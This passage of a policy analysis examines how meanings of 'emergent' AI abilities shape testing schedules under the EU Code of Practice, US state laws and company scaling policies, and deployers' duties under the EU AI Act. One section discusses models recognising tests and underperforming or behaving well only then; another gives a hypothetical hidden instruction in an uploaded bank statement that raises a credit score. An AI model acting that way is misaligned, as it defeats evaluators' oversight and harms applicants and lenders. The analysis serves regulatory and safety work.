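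That combination is more convincing than any single number. A regulator can use compute to identify early which developers to watch. Tests of the finished model come closer to measuring risk, but they have the familiar problems of scoring and elicitation, so a law that relied on them would need much more detailed rules than one based on a compute threshold.

### Whether "emergent" needs a definition

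The argument for defining "emergent" is that signatories and regulators should be able to tell when someone has complied. This has become more pressing since 2 August 2026, when, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission became able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. Without a definition, a company might submit a curve of benchmark scores as evidence that it looked for emergent properties, when the AI Office expected a record of open-ended tests.

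But a definition could easily have made Measure 3.2 worse. If the drafters had used the best-known scientific meaning, a sudden jump in ability with scale, a provider could have tried to avoid the duty by rescoring its results until the curve looked smooth. If they had defined emergent abilities as those that forecasts failed to predict, a provider that had made no forecasts might have argued that none had failed. Krakauer and colleagues' strict definition would have required an understanding of a model's internals that researchers do not yet have for most abilities.

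Leaving "emergent" undefined also does little harm in Measure 3.2. The term overlaps heavily with "unexpected behaviours" and "capability boundaries", and a signatory has to do the open-ended testing whichever of the three it expects to find. The flexibility is useful there, but it would be a fault in a provision that decided which models a law covers or when a company pays a fine, because a company needs to know in advance whether such a rule applies to it.

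It remains unclear how much testing is enough, and defining "emergent" would not settle that. The AI Office could help by publishing examples of adequate open-ended testing. Signatories already have to report how they ran each relevant evaluation and provide at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. For open-ended tests, they could also list the subjects their testers explored and any behaviour that the training goals do not explain. An inspector could then judge the testing without first deciding whether a finding was "emergent".

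## How each meaning changes the frequency of testing

The meaning of "emergent" that a developer has in mind heavily affects when it should test a model again. Testing on fixed dates suits an ability that grows steadily, but it gives no warning of an ability that appears all at once. It may also miss misbehavior that starts only after someone connects the model to a new tool.

### A safety margin for steady growth

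Suppose an ability doubles every d months and stands at level C today. After t months it will have reached C × 2^(t/d). Setting that equal to a danger threshold T and solving for t gives the time left:

t = d × log₂(T/C)

METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in 2026. Time horizons are not a legal threshold, so the figures here only illustrate the timing, but companies could adopt one as a threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, includes a cyber risk tier that begins when a model can solve, half the time, attack problems that would take a median expert eight hours. At that rate, a company whose best model has a two-hour horizon on such problems would reach the tier after two doublings, or about 7.2 months. From a four-hour horizon, it would take about 3.6 months, so a test in six months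 would come too late.

The same formula gives the smallest safe margin. If a company tests every i months and needs r months to finish the tests and act on the results, the ability can grow by a factor of 2^((i + r)/d) before the company responds. T/C must be larger than this factor at each test. The table leaves out the response time and compares METR's 2026 doubling time with its earlier estimate of seven months.

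| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

A company that tested every six months and kept a twofold margin would have been safe under the earlier estimate. At the newer rate, the ability would use up that margin in 3.6 months. To keep testing every six months, the company would need a 3.2-fold margin, or a 3.8-fold margin if it allowed one month to respond.

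This growth takes place across successive models. The horizon of a single released model is not expected to triple in six months, because its parameters stay the same unless the developer trains it further. The calculation therefore applies to the developer's strongest model at the time, even if that model is used only internally. A released model can still improve when people find better prompts or give it better tools, but these gains are irregular.

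The doubling time also has to come from tasks like the ones being tested. METR's figure comes mostly from software tasks. Using the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks would change the 7.2 months above to 9.4. There is no comparable data series for biological weapons, so a developer would have to guess the doubling time and should choose a wide margin.

### Sudden abilities and new exposures

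If an ability can appear in a single step, a safety margin offers no protection, because a model may be far below the threshold at one test and above it at the next. Suppose a company tests every six months and a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any time in between. On average, people could be using it for three months before anyone tested for it. Monthly tests would cut that to about two weeks.

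Testing a model before each change that lets it do more or lets more people use it can reveal an ability before the change takes effect, as long as the test is good enough to detect that ability. METR's template calls for tests before new teams get access, before the model receives new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations, followed by a full assessment before release.

The template also calls for a test at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Within a single training run, this leaves a long gap before the last test. If a 100-day run uses compute at a steady rate, the doublings fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, so an ability that appeared on day 51 would not be tested until the run was over. Induction heads formed over 1–2% of a large model's training run, and a change that quick would fit easily into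 the gap. The delay matters little while the model sits unused on the developer's computers, but it matters more if staff start using checkpoints early, so a test before first internal use is more useful than a test at one extra doubling.

### Earlier warning from finer scores

The formula for steady growth requires a value for C, which a score of zero on an all-or-nothing test does not provide. A model with that score could be one doubling or ten doublings away from the threshold.

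Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model's chance of failing each step starts at 50% and halves every six months. If failures are independent and the model always attempts every step, the scores change as follows.

| Month | Average steps completed | Attacks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 5.6% |
| 12 | 8.8 | 26% |
| 18 | 9.4 | 52% |

If the danger threshold is a 50% success rate, the model crosses it shortly before month 18. At month 6, counting steps already shows that failures have halved, but a test with 20 attempts has a 31% chance of recording no complete attack. A developer that counts steps therefore has about a year to prepare, while one that records only complete attacks may have six months.

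When an apparent jump is a measurement effect, the developer mostly needs a better test rather than more frequent testing. Repeating a coarse test every month would help by adding attempts, but the developer could get the same benefit by running all the attempts at once.

### When results depart from the forecast

A testing interval based on a doubling time is only as reliable as the estimate of that doubling time. A developer can guard against a wrong forecast by recording the result it expects before each test, then using the actual result to set the date of the next one.

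Suppose the company whose model has a two-hour horizon assumes a seven-month doubling time. It expects to reach the eight-hour threshold in 14 months, so testing every six months seems safe. At the first test it expects a horizon of about 3.6 hours and finds 6.3. The threshold is now a little over two months away if growth returns to the old rate, and 1.2 months away if the new rate continues. Either way, the company can't wait another six months to test again. A result well below the forecast would justify a longer interval, though one low score could also mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability.

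Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a departure from trend as a threshold in itself. Anthropic counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if two conditions hold. Progress in AI capabilities must run, or be expected to run, at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more compute together have the effect of a ninefold scale-up in a normal year. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold scale-up.

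Catching the acceleration early takes several measurements a year. In one quarter, progress would be about 1.7-fold at the normal rate and 3-fold at double the rate, a difference that a good test could probably detect. A company that measured once a year would see the acceleration only after the 81-fold increase.

### Changes that call for a new test

Retesting the same model in the same set-up mostly shows how much results vary from run to run. Tests for behaviour nobody designed are more useful after the model or its set-up changes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code changed how it answered questions about money, and dividing a task among several Claude agents made them worse at catching sepsis. A test just before either change would have missed the problem.

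A developer can't run every test after every small edit to a prompt. A workable compromise is to run a short, broad test after each change, then a full assessment if the results shift. Some changes happen without the developer, such as when customers start running a model in teams, and the developer can learn of those only by monitoring use.

Risks that are emergent in the everyday sense require a review of outside evidence, on set dates and after important events. A review may lead to a new test even if the model and its tools have not changed. For example, if someone publishes a new way of hiding instructions in documents, last month's test no longer covers the attacks the model will face.

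### How the Code combines the rules

The timing rules in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* make sense only if abilities can grow steadily, appear suddenly, surprise forecasters and depend on a model's surroundings, so the Code doesn't choose among these approaches.

| Provision | What signatories do, and when | Meanings it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | Failed forecast; also steady growth |
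| Measure 1.2 | Run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life | Jump; undesigned behaviour |
| Measure 1.2 | Complete a full assessment before release | Jump; undesigned behaviour |
| Measure 1.3 | Assess the whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate | Newly arisen; failed forecast |
| Measure 4.1 | Keep a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable | Failed forecast; also steady growth |
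| Measure 7.6 | Update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, and whenever its safety case is materially undermined | All except the measurement effect; also steady growth |

The Code sets no separate testing date for measurement effects, which is reasonable because they concern the quality of tests. It addresses them through its standards for evaluations, such as large enough samples and adequate statistical power.

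Signatories choose their own trigger points for testing and must justify them. Measure 1.2 suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or what the model can act on. According to European Commission guidelines that METR quotes, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, so the first trigger point can come long before release. The tests may be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards for evaluations, so a reassuring result is weak evidence. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment.

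The six-month report requires a new full assessment, although signatories may reuse the parts that are still appropriate. If the ability in question grew as fast as time horizons, the margin would have to allow for at least 3.2-fold growth between reports. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". A signatory already has to explain the assumptions behind its capability timelines, so it could easily state the growth rate that its margin assumes, which would let the AI Office check the calculation.

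The twelve-month interval in Measure 1.3 applies to assessing the company's procedures, not to testing its models, for which it would be far too long at that rate. The assessment covers whether the procedures suit the way the company will develop models over the next year, and whether the company has followed them. Serious incidents, near misses or a material change in a model's abilities can bring the assessment forward.

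#### Exceptions to the six-month rule

A signatory can skip the six-month update in three situations, one of which is that the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. Unchanged parameters do not quite establish this, since prompting may have improved. Measure 7.6 separately lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as a reason to update. A signatory that relies on the exception would therefore be wise to rerun some tests with current methods.

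Another exception applies if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves work on a report that would soon be out of date, and the new model needs its own full assessment anyway. However, the exception depends on the planned release date. If a launch three weeks away were delayed until three months away, the company would have to write the report after all.

The remaining exception covers a model that, compared with one already assessed, is "similarly safe or safer" for every risk identified. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, within a negligible margin of error, and the signatory must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Whether a model qualifies can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In the ten-step example, the models at months 0 and 6 could both score zero on complete attacks and look equally safe, although one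 makes half as many mistakes as the other. The Code requires an allowance for measurement error, but a signatory should also compare the models using scores that give partial credit before relying on this exception.

#### Updates between reports

Some events require an update before the six months are up. They include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, changes in how others build the model into their products, and a serious incident involving a similar model. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before the change reaches the market. For other events, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

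Signatories also have to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and update the report if one of those conditions occurs. This is a good safeguard against failed forecasts, because the company commits to a warning sign before it has a reason to explain it away.

The six-month rule covers only the most capable models a company has on the market. A stronger model that it uses internally falls mainly under the trigger points, which the company sets itself.

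### Deadlines in three US states

American state laws focus more on internal use. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give the deadlines for these summaries.

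| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the developer's safety framework | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the state office agrees to | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule; the wording leaves the agency's power to refuse unclear |
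| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

New York's law resembles California's because lawmakers replaced much of their original text with language close to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to publish a safety framework also begins in 2028.

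None of the three laws sets an interval for testing a model. The yearly review covers the framework document, and the quarterly summary covers "any assessment" of internal use, so a developer that made no assessment in a quarter would have little to send. The firmest trigger is a release, because a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. This trigger suits abilities that appear suddenly, but each developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial.

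A developer's framework can also set its testing schedule, and all three laws require large developers to comply with their frameworks. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that promises a test every three months can therefore be penalized for missing one. Promising to test "regularly" is much less risky, which gives companies a reason to be vague. New York's law counters this slightly by requiring the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail".

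Requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days gives a state more time to respond and to warn other developers. If an ability appeared suddenly, the report may be the first that anyone outside the company hears of it.

### How companies' own intervals changed

Anthropic's record shows that a fixed interval can be hard to keep. It tested every three months under the first version of its policy, from September 2023. In October 2024 it reported finishing one round three days late and extended the interval to six months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay had allowed better elicitation and that the company wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

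The explanation is plausible, since a poor test every three months can be worse than a good one every six. But the longer interval needs a larger margin. The required margin rises from a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months, and from 1.8 to 3.2 if it is 3.6 months.

The first policy included a "6x scaling buffer" to leave room for further scaling before a model became dangerous. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, because its methods could not predict abilities confidently enough. It relied on rough predictions and judged the danger small as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The company's confidence in its schedule therefore depended partly on the assumption that abilities would not improve suddenly.

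Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company release a model under existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The reports cover all publicly released models, and internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significant additional risks. They assess the overall level of risk as well as test results. A revision in May changed how the company updates its assessment of a single model between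 reports, and the July 2026 version keeps the commitment.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for rewriting its policy. First, if it paused to add safeguards while less careful companies carried on, the world might end up less safe, so it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Second, it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it now prefers a reasoned case for safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that flexibility is the new policy's basic principle and that the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. This criticism is fair. A reasoned case can take account of more evidence than a fixed test, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has kept its word.

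Other developers first scheduled tests by compute rather than by date. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the 100-day run described above, a sixfold gap would leave the last 83 days without a scheduled test. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version also covers significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, which suits testing for undesigned behaviour.

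### What frequent testing costs

If each round of thorough testing took 20 business days, as in the Code's example, two rounds a year would occupy testers for 15% of the roughly 260 working days, and four rounds for 31%. Twelve rounds would take 240 days, leaving testers almost no time to improve their methods.

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each round has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a model has crossed a threshold, two rounds a year give about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and twelve give about 46%, assuming the errors are independent. A company can require a second test to confirm the first, but it must then decide whether to restrict the model while it waits for the result.

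#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated once models solve nearly all of it, as Mythos Preview did with the UK AI Security Institute's longest cyber tasks. In the interval formula, a saturated test gives only a lower limit on C, so the time left may be much shorter than it appears, and running the same test more often won't show how much shorter.

New tests take more work as models improve. Another year of tenfold growth would raise METR's longest measured horizon from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks of that length would take 16,200 hours of skilled work, about eight years for one person, and models would have improved again by the time it was finished.

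#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that AI may be increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". The Code counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of ordinary sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. In 100 test sessions, the chance of seeing the harm at least once is about 10%, compared with 63% if the model never recognised a test. Running 1,000 sessions would raise the chance to 63%. More testing therefore helps if the model fails to recognise some tests, but no number of sessions will reveal the harm if something in the set-up lets the model recognise every test.

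Repeated testing can make the results less reliable if test material leaks into training data, because a later model can learn the answers or learn what a test looks like. The Code bars signatories from training on outside evaluators' tests without permission. It also suggests methods that don't use artificial tests, such as monitoring real use, paying people to report flaws and reading a model's hidden reasoning. These methods can reveal undesigned behaviour that a test would not, but only after people have started using the model.

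### Continuous and independent testing

The Commission guidelines that METR quotes require developers to assess systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life. They allow developers to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions". In practice, this means running cheap automated tests most of the time and expensive expert tests at those points. This division is sensible, but the word "continuous" can give a false sense of safety, because running the same multiple-choice questions every night will not reveal an ability that takes an expert two weeks to bring out.

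Outside testers can look for things a developer doesn't want to find. After a model's release, the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Anthropic also has outside experts review some of its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

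*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It argues that if lawmakers act early they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait they may leave people exposed to serious harm. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations able to evaluate models. Without enough qualified evaluators, more frequent independent testing would mean longer queues or poorer tests.

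*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. For example, METR's doubling time changed enough that a legal testing interval based on seven months would have become too long within about a year and a half. But this is an argument only against writing one number into law. A legislature could instead require each developer to publish its testing interval, the growth rate it assumes and the resulting margin, and to revise all three when its forecasts prove wrong.

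Illinois will try a more modest form of verification, a yearly audit. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. It gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking to protect its secrets. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and does not have to test any model. A year is a reasonable interval for that, because an auditor can establish in 2028 whether a company ran the tests it had promised to run before giving a model new tools, even if the company has replaced the model by then.

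## What each meaning asks of deployers

The Code of Practice requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test for emergent properties, but only if they have signed it. A bank or hospital that uses such a model has no equivalent duty. Its duties under the EU AI Act depend on what it uses AI for, not on whether an ability or a risk was "emergent".

A deployer would still be unwise to rely on the provider's tests alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines a model with particular tools in a particular workplace. In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small office shop. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games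 console. Evidence from two sites is only anecdotal, but it shows that a good result in one office may be a poor guide to results in another.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document a model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build systems on it. The company that builds the system then writes instructions for the deployer. Even if the model's provider finds an odd behaviour, a bank using the system may hear about it only if both companies think it worth passing on.

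### Duties under Articles 26 and 27

Most deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring.

Article 26, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, requires deployers to follow a high-risk system's instructions for use and to have competent people oversee it. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

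Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. A deployer doesn't have to work out whether the risk is new, was there from the start or should have been predicted. But the Act ties monitoring to the provider's instructions, so a deployer that checks only what the instructions list could miss behaviour the provider didn't anticipate.

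Article 27 also requires an impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, these deployers must describe who it is likely to affect, how it could harm those people, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. They send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when any of this changes. Deployers draw on information from the provider and don't have to run any tests, so the assessment is better suited to known risks than to undesigned behaviour.

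None of these duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, mainly because technical standards were not ready. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, so for 16 months the Commission can enforce duties on a model's provider while a bank that uses the model to score credit has no duty under Article 26 to monitor it.

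If a system is lawfully on the market before its start date under the high-risk rules, those rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. This exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. A bank could keep an old credit-scoring system and have no duties under Article 26 until an update significantly changed its design. This gives the bank a reason to put off updates, including ones that fix faults.

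### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The deployer then needs technical documentation, a risk management process and a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, it carries out the assessment itself.

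As amended, Article 25 requires the original provider to supply the new one with documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This is useful for undesigned behaviour, because the original provider may already have seen some of it. But the original provider does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a ban still takes on all of a provider's duties, without any right to this help.

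Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that Article 25 separately requires suppliers of components to agree in writing what help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. The rule has no exception for suppliers that ban high-risk use, so it is unclear whether they must still help. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the project or gave input. The gaps Schnurr identifies are visible in the Act's text, but Schnurr's preference for keeping routine updates free of new duties also suits those members.

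A bank's role also depends on what the system's provider has written. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a bank's position would be roughly as follows.

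| How the lender gets its system | Lender's likely role | Help it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a finished credit-scoring product | Deployer | Instructions for use |
| Uses a general-purpose system whose provider has not effectively excluded high-risk uses | Deployer, because the system is already high-risk | Instructions for use |
| Uses a general-purpose system whose provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses | Provider, because it has changed the purpose | Possibly a written agreement |
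| Builds its own credit tool on a general-purpose model | Provider | The model's documentation and a written agreement |

Casual use is harder to classify. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates. If such use were enough to change the system's purpose, many employers would become providers without realising it.

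### Small amounts of fine-tuning and the compute test

A separate test covers companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission suggests using as an indicator whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

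Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the share of compute depends only on the amount of data:

share of original compute ≈ fine-tuning tokens / original training tokens

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning data comes to 3 million tokens, or 0.00003% of the original training data. The company would need about a million times as much data to reach the compute test's one-third threshold. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, so a change like that can fall far below the threshold.

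The Commission could still argue that a broadly malicious model poses a significantly different systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only an indicator. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold and does not give them a provider's duties, and a company could reasonably rely on that. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

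The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly. That is plausible, but a smaller modification might do so too. A better reason for a high threshold is the burden on those who cross it. Anyone who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, which would be out of proportion for thousands of businesses that fine-tune a model on their own documents. Requiring a short, broad test of behaviour after fine-tuning would fit the evidence better than a choice between full provider status and no duties at all.

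Many customers fine-tune through an online service and never hold the model's parameters. The Commission suggests that control of the parameters may help decide who counts as the modifier. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), changes by the original provider remain part of the same model's lifecycle. The original provider could therefore stay responsible for a model even when its new behaviour comes from data a customer chose.

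### A lender's credit system

When a bank buys a credit-scoring product built on a general-purpose model and uses it to assess individuals' loan applications, the bank is the deployer. The vendor provides the product, and another company provides the model. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate "the creditworthiness of natural persons" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* notes that some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk category, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. However, the Act denies that exemption to systems that profile people, as credit scoring generally does.

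A bank can meet the Act's monitoring obligation by complying with the governance requirements of EU financial law. The Act does not expressly extend this rule to the duties to report a risk and suspend use, so a bank should probably assume that those duties still apply.

#### The vendor updates the model

Suppose that, once the rules apply, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that can read handwritten payslips, which the old one could not. The bank needs to know which of its decisions will change. It doesn't have a series of models that could show a jump in ability, and it doesn't need one.

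A bank can check whether a new version of its model makes different decisions by running the old and new versions on past applications. Suppose each version approves 7,000 out of 10,000, but the new one refuses 400 people whom the old one approved and approves 400 whom it refused. The approval rate is the same, although 8% of the decisions have changed. If most of the newly refused applicants work part-time, the bank may have found behaviour that nobody designed.

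A small change in the model can also cause a large change in decisions. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is 5% or more, and 1,200 applicants have estimates between 4.5% and 5%. If an update raised every estimate by half a percentage point, the bank would refuse all 1,200. This is like emergence as a measurement effect, except that the all-or-nothing score is a real decision about a loan. To understand the change, the bank has to look at the estimates themselves, and it may then need to move the cutoff.

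Article 15 requires the product's instructions to state the system's accuracy, so the bank can also detect a failed forecast by comparing that figure with actual defaults. If the stated accuracy implies 30 defaults in 1,000 loans and 50 borrowers default, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, though a recession might. Defaults take months to appear, so the bank can't use them as its only check.

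The vendor must decide whether the swap is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. This depends partly on whether the original assessment foresaw such a change. Schnurr observes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. The bank must keep monitoring and must update its impact assessment if the affected groups or risks have changed.

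The Act does not settle whether swapping the model is in itself a substantial modification. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which the Commission planned for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

It is also unclear who is responsible when an update to one system affects another. In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a vendor recalibrates a hospital system that scores patients' risk before surgery. A ward alarm uses those scores to set its thresholds, so it may start to perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The bank could have the same problem if another vendor's tool used the credit score to set interest rates.

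#### The bank adds tools

Now suppose the bank gives the system access to customers' transaction records, and the system begins to lower the scores of people who spend a lot at pharmacies. This is undesigned behaviour, and in effect it penalises illness.

Because the bank made the change, it becomes the provider and needs a new conformity assessment if the original one did not foresee the new tool and the tool affects the system's compliance. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr cites, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. That saves work on an ordinary product, but it is hard to predict which parts of a model's behaviour a new tool will leave unaffected.

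A system can also end up doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the bank's staff use a general assistant to manage their inboxes, and it starts ranking loan applicants while clearing a backlog. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider wrote in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, which may never mention credit. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the provider and the organisation using the system. Until that guidance exists, the bank's best protection is to deny the assistant access to loan applications.

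#### The bank fine-tunes the model

If the bank fine-tunes the model on its own past lending decisions, any unwanted side effects are again undesigned behaviour. The compute test will almost certainly not apply, but the rule on substantial modification has no minimum amount of compute. Even a little fine-tuning could therefore make the bank the provider of the credit-scoring system without making it the provider of the model.

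Neither rule would apply to the same fine-tuning of an ordinary customer-service chatbot, because the chatbot is not high-risk. This is probably the largest gap in the Act's coverage of emergent misalignment.

The bank should test the fine-tuned system before using it, comparing accuracy and refusals across groups of applicants. It should also ask the model about subjects other than lending, to check for emergent misalignment.

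The Act is less clear about routine retraining. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Schnurr gives the example of an employer that periodically retrains a hiring system on the latest 12 months of applications. The retraining may slightly shift the system's performance between demographic groups, and whether that shift is substantial may depend on how much of it the provider anticipated.

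Small shifts can also add up. Suppose the bank retrains every three months and accepts any update that lowers a group's approval rate by less than 2 percentage points. If each update lowers it by 1 point, the bank will accept them all, and after two years the rate will have fallen by 8 points. Schnurr suggests that regulators could consider a periodic check on the combined effect of small updates, but warns that it would add to companies' costs. A bank can do much of this check cheaply by comparing each version with the one it first approved as well as with the previous one.

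#### Users find a new technique

Finally, suppose an applicant discovers that a sentence hidden in an uploaded bank statement raises the credit score, and posts the trick online. The model, tools and data have not changed. The risk is emergent in the everyday sense because people have only just noticed it, although the weakness has existed since launch. The case is also a failed forecast if the vendor had recorded that it expected such attacks to fail.

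Nobody has modified the system, so Article 25 does not apply and the vendor remains its provider. The vendor must collect and review experience from the product's use and correct faults where necessary.

The bank's duty to suspend use of the system depends on who could be harmed. If the trick only lets some people borrow more than they should, the bank may lose money without any risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it also exposes other applicants' data, the bank should report the risk and suspend use. Either way, it needs to review earlier decisions, since others may have used the trick before anyone published it.

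The wording fits less well when the technique comes from the bank's own staff. Suppose a loan officer finds a prompt that makes the model guess applicants' religion. The duty to report a risk and suspend use applies to risks from using a system as instructed, and this prompt probably breaks the instructions. The bank must still stop the practice because it has to follow the instructions, but its duty to tell the regulator is less clear.

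### Liability for unforeseen harm

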